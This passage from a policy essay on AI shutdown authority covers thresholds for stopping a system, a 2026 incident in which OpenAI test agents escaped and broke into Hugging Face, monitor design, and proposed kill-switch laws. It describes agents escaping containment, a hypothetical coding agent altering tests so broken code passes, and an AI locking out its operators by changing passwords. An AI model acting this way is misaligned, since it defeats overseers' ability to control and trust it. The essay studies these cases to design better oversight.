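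Knowing who the operators are is useful only if they have agreed to act. In the Brown scenario, the developer could have licensed its model on the condition that the firm keep a tested shutdown channel and use it on request. The firm's lease could also have allowed the data centre to cut power to the firm's racks after a defined warning, without waiting for a judge. Companies could adopt these ordinary contract terms without new chips or a treaty, but the terms would not bind someone who had stolen the weights.

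That makes it important to limit where the weights can go. Text takes up very little space, and a site that writes 100,000 words a second sends out only about 5 megabits a second. The company could therefore cap outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights at 10 megabits a second. Copying a terabyte through that connection would take

8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds

or a little over nine days, instead of 13 minutes, and the line would be suspiciously busy throughout. The cap has to be in equipment that the AI cannot reconfigure, for the same reason that the off switch does. A site that produces video would need a much looser cap. And an employee could still walk out with the weights on a portable drive, so the company also has to control who can read the file and what they can plug into the servers.

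## Who should order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

Whoever can stop an AI system will rarely know for certain that it is dangerous. If they wait for certainty, the harm may already have happened, but if they stop the system at every odd reading, nobody will be able to rely on it. How strong the evidence should be depends mostly on how much harm would come from stopping a safe system and how much from failing to stop a dangerous one.

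### When stopping is worth it

Let p be the probability that the system will do serious harm if it keeps running, L the loss from that harm, C the loss from a needless stop, and q the chance that stopping prevents the harm.

An operator who lets the system run has an expected loss of pL. An operator who stops it can lose in two ways. The system may have been harmless, so that the stop wasted C, or it may have been dangerous and the stop may have come too late. The expected loss is

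(1 − p)C + p(1 − q)L

Stopping is better if this is smaller than pL, which simplifies to

p > C / (C + qL)

Suppose a needless stop costs $50 million and the harm would cost $5 billion. If stopping is certain to prevent the harm, the operator should stop once the chance of harm exceeds about 1%. If stopping works only one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 9%, because the expected benefit of stopping is a tenth as large.

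If the chance of harm is 2% each time, an operator who follows this rule will order 49 needless shutdowns for every one that prevents harm. The 49 cost $2.45 billion in total and the other saves $5 billion, so the policy is a good one. But a manager who repeatedly shut down the company's main product needlessly would probably be fired well before the fiftieth shutdown.

Operators usually want to investigate before they decide. Suppose an investigation would settle the matter but take five hours, during which the chance of a successful stop would fall from 90% to 50% because the system might copy itself elsewhere. Replacing q in the formula with the 40 percentage points lost by waiting gives a threshold of about 2.4% for stopping at once. If the operator already puts the chance of harm above that, it is better to stop the system first and investigate afterwards. If waiting would reduce the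 chance of a successful stop by only 10 points, the operator can investigate first unless the chance of harm is above about 9%.

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether to stop, because they count different costs. A company bears most of the cost of shutting down its own product but may pay for only part of the harm to other people. If it expects to pay for a tenth of that harm, its threshold for stopping is a 9% probability of disaster rather than 1%. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for the company's lost sales, is biased toward stopping. And someone who thinks the worst case would cost $5 trillion should want to stop at a probability of 0.001%, which means at almost any sign of trouble.

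Nobody can measure p or L for an AI system with much accuracy, so the formula is more useful for seeing whether an argument raises or lowers the threshold than for calculating a number during an emergency.

### How OpenAI decided in the summer of 2026

OpenAI published a technical report after its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The report gives a fairly full record of what OpenAI's staff noticed and how they responded.

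| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which they traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An internal service had failed, and someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
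| July 19 | The monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| July 20 | The agents might have been involved in the Hugging Face break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all |
| July 23 to 25 | | Reported all work with that family of models shut down, then stopped all training and use of the main model |
| July 29 | Another version from the same family was still running | Shut it down |

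The break-in took place between July 11 and 13. The June alert came two weeks before it started, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came six days after it ended. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The staff on call in June presumably expected some alarming activity, because the test was supposed to measure hacking ability. But pausing an internal test surely costs very little compared with a break-in at another company. If, to use invented figures, a stop would have cost $100,000 and the possible harm was $100 million, the staff should have stopped the test once they thought the chance of that harm was above about 0.1%. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

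The decision to resume on July 7 may have mattered more. By then the staff had blocked the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of agents communicating with one another. The next day, agents reached the public internet by another route. Both this incident and the 1993 Pegasus launch needed a rule about who may restart and what they must know first, as well as a rule about stopping.

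On July 19, the first attempt to stop the test came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI did not find and shut down the last version of the model until July 29. Nothing suggests that this version was doing any harm, but OpenAI needed ten days to be sure that it had stopped a model on its own computers. That delay is a good reason for developers to keep an inventory of the models they are running.

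OpenAI has since made a pause the default unless staff can show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff may end the experiment themselves. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the staff it pages don't respond within a short period, and on a tool to halt every test of a given type across the company. It plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return to service.

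Thirty minutes is about a tenth of the time OpenAI took on July 19. The total delay could still reach an hour, because the company's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something, and that period could be added to the first. The automatic backstop is important because staff who are asleep can't follow a rule that tells them to pause.

### False alarms and second signals

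How much disruption such a rule causes depends on how often the monitors are wrong. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, and one task in a million is dangerous. Their monitor catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. The staff will get about 100 alarms a day, each with about a 0.09% chance of being real.

That is plenty of evidence for pausing the flagged task, which might cost a few hundred dollars, but far too little for shutting down a whole service at a cost of $50 million. Checking 100 daily alarms for half an hour each would also take 50 hours of staff time a day, so an understaffed company would end up pausing most of the flagged tasks without looking at them.

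If a second signal, from network equipment outside the servers, is as accurate as the monitor and flags the same task, the chance that the danger is real rises to about 45%, which is enough to justify stopping the whole service. This holds only if the two signals go wrong for unrelated reasons. Two monitors that read the agent's written reasoning would make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence. The ranges require two independent tracking sources for a similar reason.

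### What the proposed laws would require

OpenAI could stop its own tests without anyone's permission. Lawmakers are more concerned with companies that cannot or will not stop.

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers companies that offer others access to an AI system, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down.

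The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction counts as one, and so does hiding something from a monitor. Unintended conduct counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The last kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

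In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* asked officials for advice on requiring a kill switch for the most advanced models and having an independent organisation continually check that it works. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting proposals, which appeared on November 18. Companies would have to develop verified shutdown protocols for their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026).

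Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems in uses that the law classes as high-risk, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. The person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
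| Trigger | A covered incident outside testing | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | The overseer's own judgement |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | The person assigned to oversee the system |
| Required capability | Stop output, cut off users, shut down | A protocol for shutting the model down | A stop button or similar procedure |
| Testing | None required before an order | Outside verification and a demonstration | No drills required |
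| Appeal | To the Secretary, and to a federal court | For legislators to settle | None, because no official gives an order |
| Must the switch be separate from the AI's software? | No | Not mentioned | No |

Other proposals are less specific about stopping a model that is already running. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte under which licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Three other House members outlined a SAFE AI Act on November 19. It would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

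Senate negotiators have discussed a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Blocking a release is more like refusing permission to launch than ending a flight. The Senate has also blocked an attempt by Republican John Kennedy to speed up a separate kill-switch bill, according to Mark (2026) in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*.

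Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) quotes the argument that a country with its own switch would remain vulnerable to systems built in the United States. That is right about foreign systems, but a British switch could still stop an AI running in a British data centre.

None of the American bills is law. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to enact shutdown powers before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California's legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

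In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his September order revived parts of the bill.

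The old bill's timing now looks sensible, because a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the model that caused most of the damage in July. That model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### An independent inspector is not an independent switch

The AI Kill Switch Act requires a "technical capability" to shut a system down but does not restrict what that capability can depend on. A company could comply by building a shutdown command into the same software that serves the model and running it from the same administrator accounts and over the same network, all of which might fail in an emergency.

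California's order uses "independent" to describe the organisation that checks the switch, not the switch itself. An honest outside inspector could test a switch every month and find that it works, even though it depends on the AI system's own servers. The inspector would discover this dependence only by testing the switch with those servers in a failed or hostile state. Lawmakers could add one sentence requiring the switch to work even when the AI system and the software managing its servers ignore every order.

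The inspectors also have trouble staying independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The state's advisers suggest that officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose and hire their own.

The federal bill is weaker on testing. The government would verify a shutdown only after ordering it and receiving the company's report that it was done. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That grace period is reasonable for a late form, but it would also give a company a month to repair a shutdown switch it found broken during an emergency, whereas on a rocket range a faulty termination receiver is a reason not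 to launch.

### Should the company decide?

The company running a system usually knows the most about it and can act soonest. It can pause a single agent without proving anything to a court, and it can tell which odd-looking readings are normal. Any outside authority would have to get this information from the company, which takes time.

But OpenAI did not stop the test in June, despite knowing more. A company has reasons to hesitate that are unrelated to the evidence. It loses revenue and some of its customers' trust when it shuts a system down, and its engineers may have spent months building that system. Legal liability reduces this bias by making the company pay for more of the harm. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, and if such suits succeed, other companies will have more reason to stop early.

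Companies can also make it easier for staff to pause a system when they should. An on-call engineer who has to justify a pause will tend to wait for more evidence. OpenAI's rule requires the engineer to justify continuing instead. A written promise from the company that nobody will be penalized for a needless pause would also help, since many pauses should turn out to be needless.

### Should a government decide?

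A government can consider harm that the company would not pay for, and can act against a company that refuses. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office also argues that officials need clear authority because they have had to improvise. In June, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because of the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models, and this led the company to withdraw both models from all users. A law written for the purpose could have let officials ask for something narrower.

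Critics point out that the proposals leave their most important terms undefined. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. Bureau of AI similarly objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgement rather than measurements.

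The AI Kill Switch Act is more precise, but it defines losing control very broadly. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program might instead alter the tests so that the broken program passes. The agent would arguably have pursued a goal nobody intended, so the company could face an emergency order. The order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down the whole service over one bad repair, but the Secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

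In other respects the definition may be too narrow. It excludes anything in "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour in controlled conditions. The exclusion is reasonable because companies might otherwise avoid the tests most likely to reveal a problem, but the July incident began in a test. Lieu's office says the bill addresses that incident, and a court might agree that a test stops being controlled once the agents reach another company's systems. Stating this in the bill would be safer.

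The $500 million threshold leaves another gap. The mid-sized firm in the Brown University scenario would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. The developer might be covered, but it had no control over the firm's leased servers.

A government could also abuse a broad shutdown power to punish a company that had criticised officials, refused a military contract or helped a political opponent. This is a realistic worry because the Pentagon and Anthropic have already been in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. An official with a grudge would need only one case of a model doing something its developer did not intend, and every large developer has many such cases.

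Courts can limit abuse of a shutdown power, but they act slowly. Colgan and colleagues concluded that a court order to cut power would take too long to stop a fast-moving system. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this delay by letting the government order a shutdown before a court reviews it. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request that gets no answer by then is treated as refused. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

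A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the Secretary had to answer. If the service earned $10 million a day, the company would lose $70 million, on top of its customers' losses. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order. An order that lapsed after three days unless a judge extended it would be almost as useful in an emergency, and a mistaken one would do less damage. By the formula at the start, less damage from mistakes would also justify acting on weaker evidence.

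Some companies might prefer to disobey. The fine for ignoring an order is up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from the system would lose more money by obeying. The Secretary can ask the attorney general to sue, but suing brings back the delay that the bill is meant to avoid. Under any of these American proposals, officials would give an order and the company would have to carry it out, whereas range staff operate the termination console themselves. Giving officials their own switch would remove the delay, but it would also remove the last person who could question a bad order.

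### Should a machine decide?

An automatic trigger can act in seconds, and concerns about revenue or reputation don't affect it. Launch ranges gave up human judgment for the same advantages when they let a separate unit on the rocket trigger termination. Automatic triggers suit AI systems best where a stop causes little disruption and the sign of trouble is easy to measure, such as unusually heavy traffic leaving the servers that hold the model weights. Closing those servers' outbound connection for ten minutes does little harm if the alarm is false.

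An automatic trigger suits a full shutdown much less well. A machine can apply a rule about traffic, but it can't easily distinguish a model that is deceiving its operators from one that is merely confused. People who learn the rule could also trigger a shutdown deliberately, for instance by sending a competitor's service the kind of request that sets it off. So it seems reasonable to let automatic equipment make the minor, reversible stops and leave the more disruptive ones to people, with a government order in reserve for companies that refuse.

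### When people depend on the service

The cost of a needless shutdown grows as more people come to rely on AI. If hospitals, banks and air traffic controllers all used the same model, switching it off might cost $1 billion rather than $50 million. Assuming the harm from a disaster is still $5 billion and the switch always works, the probability of disaster needed to justify a shutdown would rise from 1% to about 17%. Officials would then have good reason to leave a system running even with a 10% chance that it would cause a disaster.

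Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen take this kind of worry furthest in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They call the scenarios behind the AI Kill Switch Act good science fiction and bad policy. Their example is an AI that disables air traffic control while planes are in the air, attacks the electricity grid, and changes the passwords on its servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. They are right to be wary of a badly designed switch, but if an AI can lock out its operators by changing passwords, the operators need a switch that works without a password.

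Preparation can reduce the harm a shutdown causes. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version is useful only if it doesn't share the fault and someone has kept it ready to run. Bureau of AI advises firms that rely on another company's model to work out now what would happen if it were ordered to shut down. It is easier to switch a model off if the hospitals that use it have practised working without it for a day.

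### Agreeing the criteria in advance

Ranges and launch operators agree on specific termination criteria before the flight, so the officer mostly has to recognise when one has been met.

An AI company and a regulator could do the same before a model goes into service. Bureau of AI recommends writing down the observable events, such as a model acting outside its test environment, that would trigger each level of response, and naming a decision-maker and a deputy for each level. A short list might look like this.

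| Observable event | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| A test agent scans a network it has no reason to use | Pause that test | Automatic |
| Outgoing traffic from the weight servers exceeds its cap | Close the external links | Automatic |
| Monitoring data stop arriving for ten minutes | Pause the affected agents | Automatic, unless staff restore the data |
| Two independent signals show an agent in another organisation's systems | Stop every copy of the model | Company's duty officer |
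| The company has not carried out an agreed stop within an hour | Order a shutdown | Regulator |

The first line would have stopped OpenAI's test on June 27, if the equipment had worked. The third line copies the ranges' rule on lost tracking, and would cause some needless pauses for the same reason Rocket Lab lost a healthy Electron. Under the last line, the regulator only has to establish whether the company did what it agreed to do, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is dangerous. That would also make the power harder to abuse and quicker for a court to review.

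The list of reasons for a shutdown would need frequent revision. Engineers can calculate where a falling rocket will land, so a limit line is closely tied to the harm it is meant to prevent. An AI system has no equivalent of the impact point. Network traffic and changed passwords are only indirect signs of danger, and a new model may do harm without producing any of them. The duty officer therefore needs the authority to stop a system for a reason that isn't on the list, as Major Bieringer did with the Challenger boosters. The officer should still be required to order a shutdown when a listed reason applies.
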